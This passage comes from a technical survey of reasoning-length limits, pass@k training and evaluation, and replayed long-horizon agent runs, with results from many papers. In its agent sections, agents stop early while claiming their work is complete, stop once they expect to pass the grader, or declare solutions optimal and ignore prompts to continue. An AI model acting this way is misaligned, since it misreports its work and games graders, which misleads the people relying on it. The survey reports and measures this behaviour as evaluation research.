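A user who cannot retrain a model can still instruct it to reason quickly. Carlon and colleagues tested several such instructions on another open model, Qwen3-14B, using 500 MMLU-Pro questions and eight runs per question. Ordinarily, the model's score rises steeply at first as it reasons for longer. In a separate set of runs, it answered 50.4% of the questions correctly with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192.

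An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 3.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.6). Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the median reasoning length fell from 1,083 tokens to 679. But the instruction also seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning. In the 2,476 pairs where neither run had finished, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points (interval 0.6 to 5.0). Early reasoning did not clearly differ in this way between gpt-oss's effort settings.

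The benefit at 2,048 tokens is uncertain. The gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.4, which includes zero. On a different 500 questions, it was 2.7 points and statistically significant, but the records of those runs were less complete.

Giving the model a numeric token limit worked less well. A prompt that announced a limit and asked the model to be concise shortened the reasoning by 12–17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at a given cap. The number itself had almost no effect. On GPQA Diamond, the median length was about 3,740 tokens when the announced limit was 512 and 3,925 when it was 16,384. The model stayed within the tightest limit only 1.9% of the time. Announcing the true limit instead of a wrong one changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −1.0 to 0.6).

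Giving a policy its token limit helps only if the policy has learned to use it. Carlon and colleagues could usually recover the exact limit from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, but mostly could not soon after the reasoning began. The limit seems to have had little effect on what the model wrote.

Telling a model to hurry partway through its reasoning can lower its accuracy. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested models by stopping them partway through their reasoning and by telling them to speed up while letting them continue. The instruction to hurry did little harm on easy tasks. On harder mathematics and programming tasks, some models ended their reasoning almost at once, a behavior the paper calls panic. They used less than 1% of the tokens they had left, and accuracy dropped by up to 30%.

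When the software ended the reasoning outright, earlier interruptions led to worse answers. Some models also kept reasoning inside the answer. Capping only the reasoning tokens may therefore not limit how long the user waits, and a test that ignores answer length can make a model look better at short budgets than it is. Carlon and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting written answers to 16 tokens.

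### The training cap and the test cap

The experiments described so far varied only the test cap. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also varied the training cap. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 900 problems about the roots of polynomials, with training caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They tested each copy on 100 new polynomial problems and on 100 problems of a kind not in the training set, which asked for the value of an arithmetic expression with mixed operations.

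In one round of tests, each copy had the same token cap as in training. In another, every copy could use up to 4,096 tokens. The second round is the important control, because a copy trained with a small cap might do badly in the first only because the test cap was also small. The main measure was whether any of ten attempts was correct, and accuracy on single attempts followed a similar pattern.

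Accuracy on the polynomial problems peaked at a training cap of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while accuracy on the arithmetic problems kept rising up to a cap of 4,096. Both patterns appeared whichever way the researchers set the test cap.

A developer who ran only the in-distribution test would have concluded that 256 tokens were enough and that training with a cap 16 times as large wasted computing. The developer would then have chosen a copy that does worse on unfamiliar problems.

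The training records suggest how the copies came to differ. With caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the model earned almost no reward at first. Then it learned to answer with little working, so its outputs suddenly became much shorter and the reward began to rise. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, its outputs grew longer throughout training.

One sample problem is to find the smallest root of 5x³ + 13x² + 4x − 4 = 0, write it as a fraction n/m, and compute |n| × |m|. The roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, so the answer is 2. The copy trained with a 128-token limit gives 2 with no working. The copy trained with a 256-token limit incorrectly lists the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2, picks −2 as the smallest, and also answers 2. The copy trained with a 4,096-token limit tries possible roots until it finds −2, divides the polynomial, and solves the remaining quadratic correctly. A grader that checks only the final answer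 gives all three full marks.

Xue and colleagues also prove that a longer computation can help on unfamiliar cases without any visible gain on familiar ones. In one of their simplified models, a network sees examples from a linear relationship and estimates its coefficients by repeating the same operation k times. The spread of the inputs is γ₁ or γ₂ in training and some other value γ in the test. For even k, the best network makes no error on the training spreads. Its squared error per coefficient on the new spread is

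[((a − γ)^k − b^k) / (a^k − b^k)]²,

where a is the average of γ₁ and γ₂ and b is half the difference between them. With training spreads of 1 and 3 and a test spread of 2, a is 2 and b is 1. The error is then 1/9 for two repetitions and 1/225 for four, while the training error is zero for both. As k grows, the network that fits the training data comes closer to gradient descent, which does not depend on the two spreads in training.

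An experiment with looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, had a similar outcome. The models had to follow a chain of four jumps through a sequence of symbols. Their accuracy was close to 100% on familiar sequences after about 2 passes, but on held-out kinds of sequence it kept improving up to about 44 passes.

The result for language models comes from one small model and one unfamiliar task, with 100 test problems of each kind and three training runs per cap. Arithmetic may also be especially favourable to long caps. The original model could presumably already write out a calculation step by step, so training with small caps may have damaged that skill, instead of training with large caps teaching a new one. This makes no difference to the developer's choice between the copies, but it affects how far the result is likely to extend to other tasks.

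A larger cap also doesn't necessarily mean longer reasoning, and longer reasoning is not always better. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) kept the training cap at 16,000 tokens and varied the penalty for long answers. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

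Nohara and colleagues traced the decline to greater variation among answers. In the versions that wrote more, the most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but individual answers differed from it more often. If a model gives the right answer in four of ten attempts and a different wrong answer in each of the other six, its most common answer is right although its accuracy is only 40%. The best length therefore also depends on whether the user takes one attempt or the most common answer from many.

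### Training for many stopping points

Instead of choosing one cap, a developer can train a model to have a good answer at several. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced a method of this kind called AnytimeReasoner. Let b₁ to b_m be budgets in increasing order, P₁ to P_m the probabilities the developer gives them, and s(b) the expected score when the software stops the reasoning at b tokens and asks for an answer. The training objective is

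J_anytime = P₁ s(b₁) + P₂ s(b₂) + … + P_m s(b_m).

This is the average of the score curve from the theory of stopping times, except that the developer chooses the weights. The model is not told its budget in advance, so one piece of reasoning can supply the scores at every budget. The main experiments used budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. If the model's answer is wrong at 2,000 tokens and right from 4,000 onwards, training can give more credit to the tokens between those two points, whereas ordinary training gives every token in the run the same credit.

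The objective is a lower bound on the full-budget score s(b_m) if the model always draws the best possible answer from its reasoning so far. The first 4,000 tokens contain everything in the first 2,000, so under this assumption a longer run can't have a lower expected score. None of the terms s(b₁) to s(b_m) is then greater than s(b_m), and their average cannot be greater either. Scores are also never negative, so the last term alone gives J_anytime ≥ P_m s(b_m). Together,

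J_anytime ≤ s(b_m) ≤ J_anytime / P_m.

With four equally likely budgets, the full-budget score lies between the anytime score, J_anytime, and four times that score. This bound alone doesn't establish Qi and colleagues' inference that improving the anytime score should also improve the full-budget score. A policy that scores 60 at all four budgets has an anytime score of 60, while one that scores 10, 20, 40 and 80 has an anytime score of 37.5. Training on the anytime objective favours the first policy, although the second scores 20 points higher at the full budget. Experiments are needed to show whether training on this objective lowers full-budget scores in practice.

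Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They compared their method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards only the final answer under the 8,000-token cap. They also tried three ways of weighting the token budgets: all the weight on 8,000 tokens, weight in proportion to the budget, and equal weights. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. The last column also averages over 32 budgets spaced 250 tokens apart.

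| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, all weight on 8,000 | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, weight in proportion to budget | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Every version of AnytimeReasoner beat GRPO at all the budgets tested, but most of the improvement came without spreading the weight across budgets. The version with all its weight on 8,000 tokens gained 2.0 points over GRPO at the full budget and 1.9 on average. It differs from GRPO in how it assigns credit to tokens, and it is also separately trained to answer from reasoning cut off at any of the four budgets.

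Moving from that version to equal weights isolates the effect of the budget distribution on the reasoning. The change gained 1.1 points on average over the budgets and lost 0.2 at the full budget. The gain was largest at small budgets, and the versions scored about the same at large ones. If a share q of users always let the model use 8,000 tokens and the others stop it at random, equal weights are better when 1.1(1 − q) > 0.2q, or when q is below about 85%. Differences this small could change if the training were repeated, but there is no sign of the large loss at the full budget that the bound would allow.

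Rewarding answers at several budgets also shortened the reasoning, without an explicit length penalty. When Qi and colleagues instead added a length penalty to GRPO, the reasoning also became shorter, but accuracy fell and training was unstable. On a model with 7 billion parameters, AnytimeReasoner improved average accuracy across the budgets by up to about 5 points. It was also more accurate than GRPO at the full budget for most of training, though accuracy at that budget fluctuated a lot.

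### Which budgets to practise

Equal weights treat every problem and every stage of training alike. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, object that an easy problem needs fewer tokens as the model improves, while a hard one may need more. They sort problems into groups by difficulty and adjust the average training budget of each group according to its current pass rate ρ:

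average budget = initial budget × (1 − αρ) + β(1 − ρ) × largest budget.

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how strongly the budget responds. If both are 0.5, the initial budget is 4,000 tokens and the largest is 8,000, a group that the model solves 90% of the time gets an average of 2,600 tokens, and one that it solves 10% of the time gets 7,400. The method also picks problems with a weight of ρ(1 − ρ), which favours those the model solves about half the time.

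Unlike AnytimeReasoner, this method gives the model its budget as an input. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy up to 8.3% higher than AnytimeReasoner's under tight budgets, and 34% fewer tokens than reasoning without a limit. They changed the reward and the credit estimate at the same time, so these figures do not show how much the choice of budgets contributed.

*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains agents that search for information and changes how often each budget is used, whereas Rahman and colleagues' rule gives more tokens to the problems that the model often fails. Its second phase of training begins with five budget levels in equal proportions, then uses the levels with the lowest accuracy more often. These are the smallest budgets, and the smallest becomes the most frequent within about 50 training steps.

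Both methods set the practice budgets according to the model's current results rather than the budgets that users choose. More practice at the smallest budget may be worthwhile even if few users choose it, because the model has more left to learn there or because the skill carries over to larger budgets. But if the skill does not carry over and nearly all users allow the largest budget, the extra practice improves scores at a budget they rarely use.

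## Experiments that compare one attempt with many

A token limit is a stopping rule for a single attempt at a problem. The user also chooses a rule for when to stop making attempts. One user might take the model's first answer, while another might have the model start over until an answer passes a check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, or until it has made k attempts.

The score under the second rule is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its pass@k on a benchmark is the average over the problems. Plotting pass@k against k gives a score curve with attempts in place of time, and two such curves can cross.

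Suppose model A always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 97.2% |

Model A solves more problems than model B when each gets one or two attempts, but B solves more from three attempts onwards. Extra attempts help only on problems that a model solves some of the time, and A has none of these. With a checker that is always right and no limit on attempts, B solves every problem, taking 3.3 attempts on average, while A never solves 40% of them.

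A tester has to estimate pass@k from samples. Making exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy result, so the standard method draws n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose all k from the n − c wrong ones. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of groups of k that contain no correct answer. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, 56 of the 252 groups are entirely wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

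Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 67.2%, but this shortcut underestimates the true value on average. The standard estimator is unbiased. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) proves this by showing that every group of k answers is itself a fair trial of k attempts, so averaging over all groups leaves the expected value unchanged. The paper also shows that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

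### Reinforcement learning at large k

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually rewards each attempt separately, so it optimises pass@1. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the original models did better once k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128 before the training than after it.

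To follow the change step by step, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and held back 821 similar ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-back problems, 1 attempt | Held-back problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
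| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the held-back problems, single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Much of the late gain in single-attempt accuracy was therefore specific to the training problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the set of 2,000 training problems about 29 times.

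The reversal was small or absent early in training. After 150 steps, the trained model was 0.8 points behind the original at k = 256 on the held-back problems and 1.0 point ahead on MATH-500. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three finished slightly ahead of the original at k = 256 on the held-back problems, and all six did on MATH-500. Their statement that the original models consistently do better at large k fits their main experiments better than it fits this comparison.

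The proposed explanation is that training concentrates probability on fewer solution paths. The model learns only from its own sampled answers, so paths that already succeed tend to gain the most probability. A path that the model rarely samples seldom earns a reward and can lose probability as the model changes.

For example, suppose the original model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. If training samples eight answers per problem, all eight answers to the hard problem are wrong 85% of the time. When that happens, a method that compares answers within the group gives the model no training signal from that problem. Suppose training raises the success rate to 95% on the easy problem and lowers it to 0.1% on the hard one. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

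Results on individual problems fit this account. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with a success rate near 100% and the number with a rate of exactly zero. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had not solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the original model assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

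The trained model's lower randomness explains part of the loss. The researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, until its outputs were about as unpredictable as the original model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's, so a user cannot fully recover the lost solutions by changing the temperature.

### Results that point the other way

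Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (*AceReason-Nemotron*, 2025) found no crossing. They started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which means the models had learned from its written solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning with about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems, raising the token limit in stages.

Researchers drew 1,024 answers to each problem in a recent part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher than its starting model at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. On two parts of the benchmark, reinforcement learning led to solutions for 30 and 23 problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 64 attempts.

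In a follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to a stronger starting model, and the lead held up less well as the number of attempts, k, increased. On AIME 2025, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. On the recent part of LiveCodeBench, it was still 5 points at k = 128.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the order of the training stages decides the outcome. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, saved copies during training, and then trained those copies further in different ways. In one sequence, they trained a copy on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then applied reinforcement learning on the same questions. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered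 pass@32. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the copy, without fine-tuning it first, both scores rose.

Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that a model that has already seen solutions to the questions only refines them, while one that has not must find its own. But Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and those models lost their lead. The two results are compatible if Bansal and colleagues' model would lose its lead only beyond k = 32, the largest value they tested. Their small model also had far more to learn. The success rate of one early copy at one attempt rose from about 2% to 18%. For some early copies, they report only the runs in which reinforcement learning worked.

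### Why the results differ

Guessing can distort the comparison when there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 128 attempts 12% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. This favours a model that has not been through reinforcement learning, because its wrong answers vary more and cover more of the range. Liu and colleagues attribute their trained model's shrinking lead on AIME to the small range of answers, but the lead would also shrink if both models' scores were approaching a ceiling.

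Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were guesses by reading the reasoning behind them, using problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the original models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing may exaggerate the reversal in mathematics, but it cannot fully explain it.

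The choice of baseline also matters. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its own base model at every k they plotted. The Nvidia researchers used a distilled model as their baseline, so it was probably already strong at large k, which makes their lead more impressive. However, a distilled baseline does not guarantee their result. DeepCoder-14B was also trained from a distilled model by reinforcement learning, and on LiveCodeBench Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern as in mathematics.

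The training data may account for that difference. Chen and colleagues examined DeepCoder's training problems and found tests that let incorrect programs pass. When they mixed problems with weak tests into their own training, accuracy on new problems suddenly dropped partway through. They did not measure pass@k in this experiment, so it doesn't prove that weak tests caused DeepCoder to lose its lead at large k.

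Longer training is another proposed explanation for the Nvidia result, since a model may need thousands of steps to find new solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model needed 1,000 to 2,000 steps just to recover from the first, shortest token limit. In the table above, however, more steps made pass@256 worse. The training problems could explain the difference. The Nvidia model drew on 49,000 problems, and in a later stage the researchers dropped those it already solved more than 6 times out of 16, while Yue and colleagues' run went through the same 2,000 problems repeatedly. An experiment that varied the number of steps and the number of problems separately could test this.

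### Training for the intended number of attempts

A developer who expects users to make k attempts can optimise pass@k directly. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times as much. With k = 1 this factor is always 1. With k = 8 it is 5.6 for a problem solved 5% of the time and 0.06 for one solved 50% of the time, so training for eight attempts puts nearly all its effort into hard problems.

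Walder and Karkhanis turn this into a reward rule. In its simplest version, when training draws n answers to a problem, each correct answer receives a reward of k/n. Each wrong answer receives k/n times the estimated chance that k − 1 of the other answers include a correct one. With n = 16, k = 8 and one correct answer, the correct answer receives 0.5 and each wrong one 0.23. With eight correct answers, right and wrong ones both receive almost exactly 0.5, and training no longer pushes the model towards the right ones. When another answer in the group is likely to be right, the model can therefore try something different without losing much reward if it is wrong.

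They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with several values of k and tested each version at several others. These are Gemma's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that were not part of its training:

| Trained for | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 37.7% | 42.0% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 61.0% |
| k = 2 | 36.8% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
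| k = 4 | 36.5% | 45.0% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| k = 8 | 35.8% | 44.4% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 71.9% |

In each of the first four columns, the version trained for that column's number of attempts does best. The same holds for Gemma on mathematics and for Llama on both subjects. Training for eight attempts instead of one lowers the score by 2 points when the model gets one attempt, but raises it by more than 10 when it gets eight.

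Differences of about a point are less reliable. In Llama's programming results after ordinary training, the second attempt adds 0.1 points, and the third and fourth together add 1.8. This could not happen if the values were exact, because each further attempt at a fixed set of problems would add no more than the one before.

On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, training Gemma for eight attempts worked better than training it for one, even when it got only one attempt at test. With one attempt, it solved 2.0% of the test puzzles after training for k = 1 and 26.7% after training for k = 8. During training, the k = 1 version found a correct answer to 12% of the puzzles, and the k = 8 version to 84%. When a model almost never succeeds, there are few correct answers to reinforce in training for one attempt, and the wider search encouraged by training for several helps even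 a user who takes the first answer.

A developer can also change the target number of attempts, k, partway through training. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps, then switched to k = 1. The model did better than an ordinarily trained one at every k above 1 and no worse at k = 1.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, tried the same sequence on logic and number puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 12.9% of the puzzles in one attempt after ordinary training, 17.9% after pass@k training, and 30.8% after pass@k training followed by ordinary training. Much of the last gain came from cryptography puzzles, where accuracy rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The second stage also added more training, which may explain part of the gain. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the three figures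 were 45.2%, 44.5% and 46.8%, so the benefit nearly disappeared.

With these methods, k cannot exceed the number of answers drawn per problem during training, which was 16 for Walder and Karkhanis. Estimates of how to change the model also become noisier as k approaches the number drawn. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from each answer's reward, so that the adjusted rewards in every group average zero. This improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for another, compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method.

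### When a learned model does the checking

Pass@k assumes a check that recognises every correct answer. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a verifier picks the one to return. With a perfect verifier, accuracy equals pass@N, but in many uses the verifier is another trained model that makes mistakes.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 2B on the MATH competition problems with one attempt and with many. Before further training, the model solved about 22% with one attempt. With 32 attempts, it solved 60.0% when a perfect verifier chose the answer but only 26.8% when a learned verifier did. The learned verifier therefore achieved about an eighth of the possible gain over one attempt. At high temperatures, accuracy with the learned verifier fell as the number of attempts grew,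 because more answers gave it more chances to pick a wrong one.

Training helped most when it used the same kind of check as the test. Training for 32 attempts with the true answers as the check raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. On HumanEval, training for several attempts raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. Training with the learned verifier was better for improving the answers that verifier chose. It raised their accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% but did not clearly improve pass@32.

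Here too, training for many attempts could improve accuracy on a single attempt. The version trained with the verifier and N = 32 beat the original at every N from 1 to 32, raising single-attempt accuracy from 22% to 26%.

### Choosing k

A test should set k, the number of attempts per problem, to the number that users will make and can check. For a chatbot that shows one answer to a medical question, k is 1. For a coding assistant that runs a project's tests and may retry three times, k is 4. A search for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify may justify a k in the thousands. If one model writes much longer answers than another, a fair comparison gives both the same computing time, and so different values of k.

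Without a way to check answers, pass@k at large k is a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. Someone who draws 256 answers and picks one at random gets the pass@1 score on average. Taking the most common answer can do better, but it fails when the correct answer is rare. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to study which problems a model can solve at all, not to measure practical value.

Even a fairly good check may not be enough for hard problems. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user stops at the first answer it accepts. That answer is correct with probability

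p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)).

Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, an accepted answer has a 90% chance of being right. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, that chance is 17%, although pass@256 is 92%. Allowing more attempts does not raise the 17%, because the model still produces wrong answers far more often than right ones. A model's gains at large k come mostly from problems it rarely solves, so a model that overtakes another only at large k needs a nearly perfect check to be the better choice.

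## Recorded agent runs scored at different budgets

Testing an agent separately at every time limit a user might choose takes a lot of compute when a single run lasts many hours. But if the agent saves its work along the way and a program grades each saved version, one recorded run can provide scores for many time limits.

Suppose an agent run with a twenty-hour limit produces versions that score 20 after one hour, 45 after three, 40 after six and 70 after twelve. If a user interrupts the run after eight hours, the score is 45 if the grader keeps the best version so far and 40 if the user gets the latest one. Nobody has to run the agent again to find these scores, because the first eight hours of the recording are exactly what the agent would have produced if it did not expect the interruption.

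A tester can also join recordings. If a run ends by itself after six hours, the first fourteen hours of another run by the same model on the same task can fill the rest of a twenty-hour budget. The joined recording gives the score of a harness that restarts the agent whenever it quits.

A replay cannot show how the agent would have acted if it had known the new rule. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, says in a note on metrics that it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

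*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the time limit affects how an agent works. It gave agents 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, then ran six models again under shorter limits. The Claude models stopped on their own after using about the same share of each limit. An agent that uses three quarters of its time would work for six hours under an eight-hour limit and three hours under a four-hour limit. Cutting off a recording of the eight-hour run at four hours would therefore score unfinished work, even though the agent would have handed in a finished version under a real four-hour limit. *OWE-Bench* also found that the limit can change how well an agent does even when it never runs out of time.

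### Runs that end before the deadline

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, replayed runs from two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and the researchers used 665 runs by seven models. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit, and 1,517 public runs by nine models. Only 724 of those public runs have a complete record of grades, so most of the FrontierSWE results come from them.

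On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. On FrontierSWE, 77% ended before the deadline, at a median of 53%. In the AutoLab runs that the agent ended, it claimed at the close that the work was complete in 87% and mentioned the time in 3%. In about 11% of the stops, the agent did not decide to stop. It announced its next step and its turn ended, wrote a command as ordinary text, or waited for approval when no user was present. Some agents may also stop once they expect to pass the grader, which is a separate problem.

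Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs to test a harness that starts a new run with the remaining time whenever the agent quits, and keeps the best graded result. This raised the average score by 4.4 points out of 100 on AutoLab (95% interval 3.0 to 5.8) and by 3.5 on FrontierSWE (2.2 to 5.5). The time allowed was the same, but the agents worked longer, by 26% of a task's limit on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. A fairer comparison is with a harness that splits the same total working time into a fixed number of shorter attempts. Restarting scored 9.6 points higher than the best such split on FrontierSWE, but only 0.8 higher on AutoLab, where the interval included zero.

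These gains also depend on a grader that picks the best attempt. When the replay instead returned the final state of the last attempt, restarting scored 7.7 points lower than a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 points lower on FrontierSWE. A user without the benchmark's grader would get a result between those of the best and last attempts. On OWE-Bench, choosing the best of eight attempts with the final grader added 14 to 18 points for the seven strongest models, and an agent that chose by its own test scores gained about half as much.

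A restart discards work in progress, so it may be better to make the agent continue. Neither benchmark recorded what happens when a stopped agent is made to continue. As a substitute, Zheng and colleagues looked for runs of the same model on the same task that were within 5 points of the stopped run when it stopped and were still working. By the deadline, these runs had gained 4.8 more points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The AutoLab gain remained when Zheng and colleagues also matched the runs on recent progress. But the runs that carried on may have had ideas left that the stopped ones lacked, and matching on scores cannot rule that out.

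In the older *PaperBench* experiment, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch in up to 12 hours. The researchers then removed the option to finish early and rewrote the prompts to encourage working in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their ranking. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited o1 better, but they changed the prompts and the stopping rule together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Preventing agents from stopping also does not guarantee that they do more work. In one run described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue.

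A harness could also restart an agent that is still working but has stopped improving. In the replays, scores fell by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE when a restart was added after 20% of the time limit without a new best score, compared with restarting only when the agent quit.

Zheng and colleagues explain this by analyzing the timing and size of the next improvement separately. A long stretch without improvement makes the next one less likely to come soon, especially on FrontierSWE, but has no detectable effect on its size. The size depends on how much room for improvement is left. When a run was 10 points behind others by the same model on the same task, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. A rule that stops runs after a long stretch without improvement therefore ends many that still have a lot to gain.

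They also tested a rule that compares a run's score with the scores other models reached on the task, estimates the gain from more time, and stops the run when that gain is too small. When runs used half of a task's time limit on average, this rule beat the best of the simpler rules by 5.9 and 5.4 points. The rule is more useful for benchmarks than for ordinary work, because a new task has no scores from other models.

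### Persistence and progress

Early stops change the shape of a score curve. A run that has ended no longer improves, so at any moment the average score rises only because of the runs still going:

slope of the score curve at time t = S(t) × g(t).

S(t) is the share of runs still working, or persistence, and g(t) is the average rate at which those runs improve, or progress.

On AutoLab, the slope was 79.7 points per full time limit in the stretch from 10% to 35% of the limit, and 9.1 in the stretch from 60% to 100%. Persistence fell from 0.81 to 0.44 between them, and progress fell from 98.3 to 20.5. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms divide the fall between them. The share due to persistence is

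ln(0.81/0.44) / ln(79.7/9.1) ≈ 28%.

More than a quarter of the flattening, which could easily pass for agents running out of ideas, therefore comes from agents leaving.

The models differ greatly in how long they keep working. The table gives each model's gain after the first 5% of the time limit, divided either by the time allowed or by the time it worked.

| Model | Median share of limit used | Gain per time allowed (rank) | Gain per time worked (rank) |
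|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

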